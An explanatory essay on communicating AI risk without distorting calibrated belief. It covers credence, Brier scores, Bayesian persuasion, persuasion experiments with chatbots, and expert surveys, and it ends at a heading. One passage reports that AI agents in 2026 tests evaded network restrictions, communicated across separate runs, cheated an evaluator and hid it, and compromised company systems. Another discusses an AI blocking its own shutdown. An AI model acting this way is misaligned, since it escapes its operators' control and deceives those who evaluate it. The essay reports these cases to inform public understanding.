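# Communicating AI Risk to the Public Without Distorting Calibrated Belief

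## What calibrated belief about AI risk means

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the chance of harm from AI systems, from harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, to catastrophes that have never happened. Governments, AI companies, scientists, journalists and campaign groups tell the public what these harms are, how likely they are and how much anyone knows about them, some to warn and some to reassure. A belief about AI risk is calibrated when it is as certain as the evidence justifies, and a message distorts belief when it leaves the audience more or less certain than that. Forecasters define calibration precisely, but it takes some care to apply their definition to an event like human extinction.

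### What "AI is dangerous" can mean

The sentence "AI is dangerous" can stand for at least four claims, and the evidence for them differs enormously.

"AI risk" may refer to present harms, such as a criminal using an AI system to write a convincing scam message. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the well-documented harms, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

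"AI risk" may refer to catastrophic misuse, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The evidence for this risk is less direct. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold novices back.

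Loss of control is a different kind of failure that can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI agent, a system that acts in the world with little human oversight, might keep pursuing a goal after its operators have tried to stop it.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, for example because AI systems seize power. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also includes a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

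This division into four kinds is one of many. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several others, including one that sorts dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and one that separates "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones. The four kinds used here also overlap, because loss of control describes how things go wrong, while existential risk describes how badly they end. A loss of control may only damage some servers that can be repaired, and misuse could lead to extinction.

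Events in 2026 made the phrase "loss of control" especially ambiguous. Between May and July, AI agents in training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly. In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. Yet Bengio and colleagues had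 written in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

Part of the conflict arises because the February report used evidence published before December 2025. Most of the rest comes from different definitions of "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did halt the summer's activity. In *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI escape control and destroy humanity?"), the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao sensibly argues that one intrusion is a long way from a world in which humans can never regain control, and that the February judgement needs checking against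 new evidence. The UN panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

Someone who hears about the break-in therefore has reason to revise several beliefs by very different amounts. Describing those amounts requires a way to express beliefs as numbers.

### Credence

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. On this view, belief comes in degrees, so "do you believe AI could destroy humanity?" is a poor question. Two people who both answer "no" may have credences of 0.001 and 0.3.

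New evidence should change credences, and the standard rule for how, conditionalization, is simple. Drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Take a pessimist and an optimist, both invented, who in early 2026 consider three possibilities:

| Possibility | Pessimist before | Pessimist after | Optimist before | Optimist after |
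|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test, and a catastrophe follows some day | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Agents break out of a test, and no catastrophe follows | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Agents never break out, and no catastrophe follows | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Then agents break out. Both people double their credence in a catastrophe, as the rule requires, and their credences still differ by a factor of ten. The doubling comes from the invented figures, but the pattern is general. The two people differ because they started with different credences, which philosophers call priors. Philosophers disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, for instance by spreading credence evenly across possibilities when there is no reason to favor one. So the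 evidence often gives firmer guidance on which way a belief should move than on exactly where it should end up.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often such claims prove true. In Dawid's example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. If a forecaster makes a hundred claims at 70% and only fifty-five come true, the forecaster is overconfident, and if ninety come true, the forecaster is underconfident. One failed claim at 70% is little evidence of poor calibration, because about three in ten such claims should fail.

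A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A useful forecaster gives a higher figure on days when rain is more likely and a lower one on days when it is less likely.

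A measure that rewards both virtues goes back to the US Weather Bureau and to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no events, its usual modern form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Ten such forecasts, seven of which come true, average (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

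Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the scale above, the constant answer of 30% would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, less than half as much. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because his formula adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain".)

The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Brier remarked that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". For example, if a forecaster's real credence is 0.7 and the stated figure is q, the expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and claiming certainty (q = 1) raises it to 0.30.

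On small samples, the better forecaster can even score worse on calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a given cardinal will become Pope. Someone who says 1% for every name is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. Suppose a well-informed observer gives the eventual winner 60%, one rival 40% and everybody else zero. Her only 60% forecast comes true and her only 40% forecast fails, so the observed frequencies don't match her stated probabilities. Her Brier score is still better, at 0.0032 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

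A forecaster can be very good at sorting likely events from unlikely ones and still state probabilities that are too extreme. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that anyone weighing a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

If a catastrophe does not happen, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 0.1%, because the first scores 0.0025 and the second practically zero. Lowering a forecast from 50% to 49.75% on another event that does not happen would improve the score by as much. But the fifty-fold difference between 5% and 0.1% matters to a government deciding what to spend on prevention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster very heavily for calling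 an event nearly impossible when it then occurs.

### An event that happens at most once

Calibration can't be checked directly for forecasts of extinction. Someone who says "5% by 2100" has made one forecast, and there is no set of similar cases to count successes in. No one would be left to score the forecast after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would fit a 30% forecast almost as well as a 5% one.

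People still state such credences. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano hopes the world will avoid that course, but people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the figure. Wiblin calls him one of the most "calibrated" people he has met. That may be true of Christiano's judgement in general, but there are no outcomes yet that could confirm whether this estimate is calibrated.

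One meaning of "calibrated" here is credence in proportion to evidence. An outsider can partly check this without waiting for 2100, by looking at whether a person's credence rose on news that was more likely if the danger is real and fell on news that was less likely, and whether the person's credences are consistent with each other. Someone who gives 10% to extinction from AI this century and 5% to any AI catastrophe this century has made a mistake, since extinction is a catastrophe. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* shows how inconsistent credences could lose someone money. A person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its opposite would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, spending $105 to get a certain $100. But consistency is easy to achieve, and the pessimist and the optimist above are both consistent.

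The other answer is to judge a person's calibration by their record on related claims that do resolve. Such a claim needs a date and an agreed source for the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives an example from economics: whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, with the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August to settle it. A similar question about AI could be whether, by a given date, AI systems will complete software projects of several weeks on their own. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under human direction and review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones of this sort. They also caution that there are no resolved cases against which to check forecasts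 of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), and that good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. Someone who is excellent at predicting next year's test results may still be poor at predicting how governments would respond to a rogue system.

Some researchers have tried a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which forecasters of long-run risks also had to predict one another's forecasts. This is a useful measure of how well people understand their opponents, but a group whose members all understand one another can still be wrong. For one-off events, then, "well calibrated" describes how a person forms and revises beliefs, not whether their probability estimate is correct.

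### Credence, confidence, worry and support for a policy

A message can change people's confidence, worry and support for a policy as well as their credence. Confidence here means how settled a credence is, though philosophers often use the word for credence itself. Two people may both say 5%, one after years of study and the other as a guess that the next article could change. Worry is a feeling, and support for a policy is a judgement about what somebody should do.

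A hypothetical pharmacist thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill millions of people within fifty years. She would not be surprised to learn that the right figure was 1% or 20%. She seldom thinks about the risk, and she favours a law that would require outside safety tests for AI companies.

She reads a long, fair account of the evidence, and only her confidence changes. Her best guess is still 5%, but anything below 3% or above 8% would now surprise her. If she had instead watched a frightening film about an engineered plague, she might have slept badly for a week but still said 5%, with the same wide range as before and the same view of the law. If an economist had persuaded her that the tests would burden small firms and leave the largest untouched, she would have dropped her support for the law without changing any belief about the danger. And if a forecaster she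 trusts had talked her down from 5% to 3%, she could have been just as unsure of the new figure, worried just as rarely, and still backed the law, because she thinks 3% is ample reason for some tests.

The pharmacist is hypothetical, and in real audiences the four may well be correlated, but the philosophy of belief supports distinguishing them. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats belief as an attitude that represents how things are and carries no particular emotion, and puts credence in the same family. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a person who is very confident of a claim but reasonably refuses a cheap bet on it because she loathes the anxiety of betting. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different policy conclusions because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

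Evidence can show that a person's credence is too high or too low, or that she is too sure of it, but how frightened she should be and which laws she should support also depend on what she cares about. If support for a testing law rises by ten points after a campaign, that doesn't show whether anyone's credence changed, or whether it moved towards the evidence or away from it.

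## Why success in persuasion does not show that a claim is true

When a campaign changes people's beliefs, its organisers learn that their methods persuade people, but not whether the new beliefs are accurate. The same methods might have worked just as well for the opposite claim, and if a technique persuades people equally well of true and false claims, its success is no sign that a claim is true. This applies both to a film that frightens people about AI and to an advertisement that calms them.

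Few persuasion techniques work equally well for true and false claims, so it matters how much easier true claims are to argue for. Several experiments since 2025 have measured this advantage and mostly found it to be small.

### Asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017) makes a well-known version of the argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He was answering an article by the journalist Tim Harford, who feared that facts had become "toothless" and hoped that engaging stories and documentaries might make people curious about science again. One of Harford's examples was the tobacco industry, which had paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

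Alexander replied that the tobacco industry can make documentaries too. The US National Institutes of Health could film a smoker who got lung cancer. A tobacco company could make a film, with every scene true, about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince people, whatever the facts about smoking.

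Alexander calls the documentary a symmetric weapon, like rhetoric and violence, because it works equally well for either side. An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. He proposes logical debate as one, since true claims should have better evidence behind them. A side that relies on symmetric weapons may still win, but only by chance, such as by having better film-makers.

Alexander argues that debate favours the truth only under ideal conditions, which he says may never occur in real life. He thinks even a productive debate needs two people who chose to take part, respect each other, agree on what the question is, have no audience judging who wins, and accept that they might be wrong. Such debates are slow and reach few people. When Alexander published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters replied that it was a good argument and that they would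 vote for Trump anyway. He also thinks people should keep using symmetric weapons, because their opponents will, as long as they don't mistake these weapons for a long-term solution.

Alexander writes about "good guys", which conflates being right with being good. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about reasoning, records Davis Kingsley's warning that some strategies are asymmetric in favour of the bad side. Television advertising, for example, favours whoever has more money. An AI company and a wealthy charity would both do well in an advertising contest, but that would not show that either was right about AI.

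Skill also makes people more persuasive in real debate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had champion debaters and ordinary members of the public argue for British policy positions in text conversations with strangers. The debaters moved their partners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the ordinary people moved it by 4.7. Both groups argued for the same set of positions, so the 3.6-point difference came from the speakers and not from how sound the positions were.

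This objection weakens Alexander's claim but doesn't defeat it, because debate only has to favour the truth slightly. If both sides have equally skilled speakers on average, differences in skill cancel out over many debates and the truth keeps its small advantage. But one side may recruit better speakers year after year, and averaging over more debates won't correct for that. Winning a debate is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, and weaker still when the winner was clearly the better speaker.

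Others object that true ideas need marketing too. *Great Product. Lousy Marketing*, a LessWrong post, criticises readers of the forum who refuse to use "dark arts", their name for persuasion that exploits people's biases. It compares them to a pacifist who wants the police to give up their weapons. The post is right that an argument can't correct people's beliefs if they never hear it.

In the replies, one commenter imagines a person who thinks hopes and fears about superhuman AI are absurd, and who tries to free people from them by posting a doctored photograph of the commenter committing a murder. That person also believes he is serving the truth. The post's author answered that framing someone for murder is far worse than anything he had proposed. He is right, but people who are sincerely wrong can use milder tricks just as well as people who are right. Another commenter pointed out that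 someone who acquires a true belief through a trick keeps the bias that made the trick work, so the next persuader can replace the belief just as easily. The author thought this was still better than having only bad ideas. It is if the first persuader was right, but the success of the trick is not evidence that he was.

Much marketing only wins attention, which is easier to defend than persuading people without evidence. A striking headline can lead readers to a table of test results, which can then convince them. Whether a good cause ever justifies persuading without evidence is an ethical question, and the answer doesn't change what the audience has learned about the claim.

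### What a strong argument is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the updating of credences, makes the point exact. Suppose a listener has a credence of 10% that a certain AI system would resist being switched off. A neutral speaker, with no stake in the answer, looks into the matter and comes back with a strong argument that it would. Suppose too that such a speaker finds a strong argument with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The argument is then three times as probable if the claim is true, and this figure of 3 is its likelihood ratio. The listener's new credence is

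(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

Now suppose the speaker is a paid advocate, so skilled that she would produce a strong argument with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the new credence is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%.

The listener is back where he started. The same result appears if the two speakers each take on a thousand claims, of which a hundred are true:

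| Speaker | Strong arguments for true claims | Strong arguments for false claims | Share of strongly argued claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral speaker | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% |
| Advocate | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |

Even if both speakers use exactly the same words, the advocate's deserve less weight, because the advocate would have found something equally impressive to say if the claim had been false. Evidence selected to lead a listener to a particular conclusion is called filtered evidence, and it can mislead even when every item is accurate.

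Most advocates find it at least slightly harder to argue for a false claim than for a true one. Suppose an advocate produces a strong argument with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Her success should raise a listener's credence from 10% to only about 12%, but her failure should lower it to under 3%. So if a well-funded campaign or a large company can offer only a weak case for its own position, that is evidence against the position.

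These calculations use only the fact that a strong argument exists. A listener who examines the argument can learn much more. The clearest case is a mathematical proof, which a competent reader can check line by line and accept even if its author is a liar. Arguments about AI risk usually rest on observations, so the listener also needs to know how the speaker chose those observations.

For instance, the advocate might show a record of one test in which the system blocked its own shutdown, and the listener might confirm that the record is genuine. Suppose the listener starts with 10% credence that the system resists being switched off. Suppose also that 60% of tests end this way if it does resist, and 10% do if it does not, because of ordinary faults. If the advocate picked the test at random, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the listener's credence should rise to 40%. But if she searched twenty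 independent tests for such a result, she would almost certainly have found one if the system resists shutdown, and would have found one about 88% of the time if it does not. The listener's credence should then rise only to about 11%.

If the listener can see all twenty records, the advocate's desire to win no longer matters, because she can't choose which ones he sees. Twelve blocked shutdowns would make the claim almost certain, and two would almost rule it out.

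### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a persuader can influence decisions using only honest evidence. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

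With no investigation, the judge's credence in guilt stays at 30% and the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would identify the guilty, and the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, the blurred investigation incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so he convicts. He acquits the other 40 because he knows they are innocent. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though he knows that only 30% are guilty, and he makes no error of reasoning.

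His average credence in guilt has not changed at all. It is 50% in sixty cases and zero in forty:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

This holds for any investigation the judge understands. If some results would raise his credence, others must lower it by enough to balance them. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision depends on a threshold. Raising a credence from 30% to 50% wins a conviction, while lowering one from 30% to zero loses none, since the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. A group that wants a law on AI testing has the same incentive if legislators will vote for the law once their credence in a danger passes some level, and so does a company that wants to keep the legislators' credence just below that level.

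Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge applies Bayes' rule perfectly, starts from the same prior as the prosecutor, and knows what the investigation could have found as well as what it did find. They also assume that the prosecutor can't suppress a result after seeing it. But people who watch a documentary about AI don't know how many interviews the director cut, and they may not know who paid for the film.

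The judge's average credence no longer matches the true rate of guilt if he misunderstands the investigation. Suppose he takes the blurred investigation to be perfect. He is then certain of guilt in sixty cases and of innocence in forty, so his average credence in guilt is 60%, twice the true rate. Therefore, if a persuader can reliably raise his listeners' average credence in whatever claim he chooses, they have misjudged how he selects his evidence.

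### What a rival persuader does and does not repair

Courts deal with this problem by giving the defendant a lawyer. Suppose the defence in the model can also order any test it likes. After the prosecutor's blurred result, the judge's credence is 50%, and the defence gains from a further test that might lower it. Whenever the credence is below 50% but above zero, the prosecutor gains from a test that might raise it. One side or the other always wants another test until the judge is certain, so he convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else, even though each side cares only about winning.

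That outcome depends on the generous assumptions that both sides can order any test, that tests cost nothing, and that the judge understands all of them. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies rivalry in general and finds that it can increase or decrease the information listeners get, depending on what evidence each persuader can produce.

A rival can expose an omission only if the rival knows about it and wants it known. Two AI companies arguing over whose system is safer may both keep quiet about a weakness that their systems share. Competition also does not help people who hear only one side, and it does not create evidence that nobody has. A listener who averages two partisans' estimates can still go badly wrong. If a campaigner says that the chance of a catastrophe is 50% and a lobbyist says zero, the average is 25% whatever the evidence supports, and the campaigner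 can raise it by claiming a higher chance.

Alexander proposes that opponents work together instead. His example is two pairs of researchers who disagreed about whether fact-checks backfire. They designed a larger study together, and all four checked the results independently, so neither pair alone controlled which results the public heard about.

### Are accurate arguments more persuasive?

Chatbots have made it much easier to study persuasion and accuracy together. A researcher can have a chatbot argue either side of a question, run thousands of conversations, and check the factual claims in each one.

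*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political opinion, chatted with a language model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one position, using one of eight strategies. They then had another model, with access to web search, rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

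The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and appeals to the listener's moral values moved it less than that. This looks encouraging for anyone who hopes that argument favours the truth.

But the facts were often wrong. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, and that share tended to fall as persuasion rose. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, opinion moved by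 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across conditions.

The false claims probably weren't what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, however, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems that hearing many claims persuades people, and that models pushed to produce more claims make more mistakes.

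The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional fundraisers ("canvassers" in the study). The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

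| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In a separate experiment, the canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

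The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. The case for each policy was as good as before, but the AI's lead over the debaters, who had by then received eight hours of coaching, dropped from 4.1 points to zero.

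Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. I would put little weight on the gap between those percentages, because there were only thirteen groups and those with more claims will usually have more accurate ones too. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

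Much of the effect was also temporary. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Are true conclusions easier to argue for?

Both studies used policy positions, which facts alone can't prove true or false, so they can't show whether a true conclusion is easier to defend than a false one. They do show that persuasion can succeed with inaccurate claims.

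Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories as false, so the chatbot was usually right when it argued against them.

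On average, the truth had little or no advantage. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. The truth did better among people whose beliefs changed the most. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

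When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. Part of the change came from conversations in which the chatbot laid out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In Alexander's terms, the instruction made the chatbot an asymmetric weapon. The asymmetry came from restricting the speaker, since listeners had shown little ability to resist false claims more than true ones.

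The restricted chatbot still increased belief in theories that were mostly false. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, as the tobacco company's film does, and checking each statement separately would not reveal this.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions that had definite answers, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the last of the five, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, which meant arguing for the correct answer about half the time. The share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer can be read as a likelihood ratio. The last column below applies that ratio to a claim with a prior of 10%.

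| Adviser | Success when right | Success when wrong | Credence after the adviser succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, on questions where participants were unsure | 76% | 82% | 9% |
| AI, on questions where participants were confident | 78% | 63% | 12% |
| Human, on questions where participants were confident | 65% | 33% | 18% |

Only the difference for human advisers was statistically significant. People who had just answered a physics question may also differ from people listening to a campaign, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that a human adviser's success can be modest evidence for a claim, while an AI's success may be almost no evidence. The human advisers may have been worse than the AI at disguising a bad case. They did worst when arguing for false answers they had initially rejected.

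The effect on calibration also depended on how sure participants had been. On questions where they were unsure, talking to the AI raised their average confidence from 21% to 76%, on a scale where zero means a pure guess, but did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. On questions where they had been confident, talking to a human or AI adviser lowered their average confidence from 90% to 78% and raised their accuracy from 50% to 61%, which brought the two closer together.

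Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. In one experiment with this feedback, 67% accepted the AI's final answer after it had been right four times, and 21% did after it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38% accepted the final answer after four right answers and 48% after four wrong ones, so participants did not trust the AI more when it had been right every time. People cannot get this kind of feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

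## Choosing a standard of accuracy when experts disagree

Judging whether a message has made public beliefs about AI more accurate requires a standard to compare them with. The true chance of extinction from AI is unknown, and experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The usual substitutes are surveys of AI researchers, the views of people with good forecasting records, forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and facts about present AI systems. Only the last two can prove a belief wrong, and they provide little evidence about extinction.

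### What AI researchers say

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports that the 1,321 people who answered the AI Impacts question gave a median (the middle answer) of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

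AI Impacts published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. The median answer to the same question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

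A small change in opinion could have doubled the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10%, and it might well have been 5% again because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

The spread of expert answers is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers, since people can usually trust an expert consensus but this field has none.

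It is also unclear how well the respondents represent AI researchers. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part. If half of the respondents gave 5% or more, they make up only seven or eight of every hundred researchers contacted, and the survey did not record the views of the 85 who didn't take part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the majority who did not respond hold such different views. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which means few people could have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who started reached the end, which suggests that the extinction questions did not make people quit. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result was not due to enthusiasts for the subject.

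Some researchers avoid AI surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would exist.

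AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that roughly 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the remaining non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of researchers answering 5% or above falls from 50% to about 46%. This change is small, and it would be smaller if fewer than 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, which AI Impacts thinks is likely.

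The 2024 survey had a lower response rate, 10% of 19,874 addresses. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where AI Impacts found its names. These researchers know the newest systems best but also have a financial interest in them.

Even with a perfect sample, the answers would depend on how the question was worded. Researchers in the 2024 survey put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Answers about extinction have varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% on all three versions of the question in 2023, but those versions are also more alike.

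Publishing a paper on machine learning does not make someone an expert on extinction. AI Impacts calls the survey answers "rough estimates" and recommends using them as a reason to study the danger, not as exact figures to act on. The answers do show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously.

Asking a chatbot provides no independent check on expert estimates. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied less than the human researchers' did. Kauk warns that the models probably repeat their training data, which include published expert polls, so their agreement with the researchers doesn't confirm the figure.

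### What skilled forecasters say

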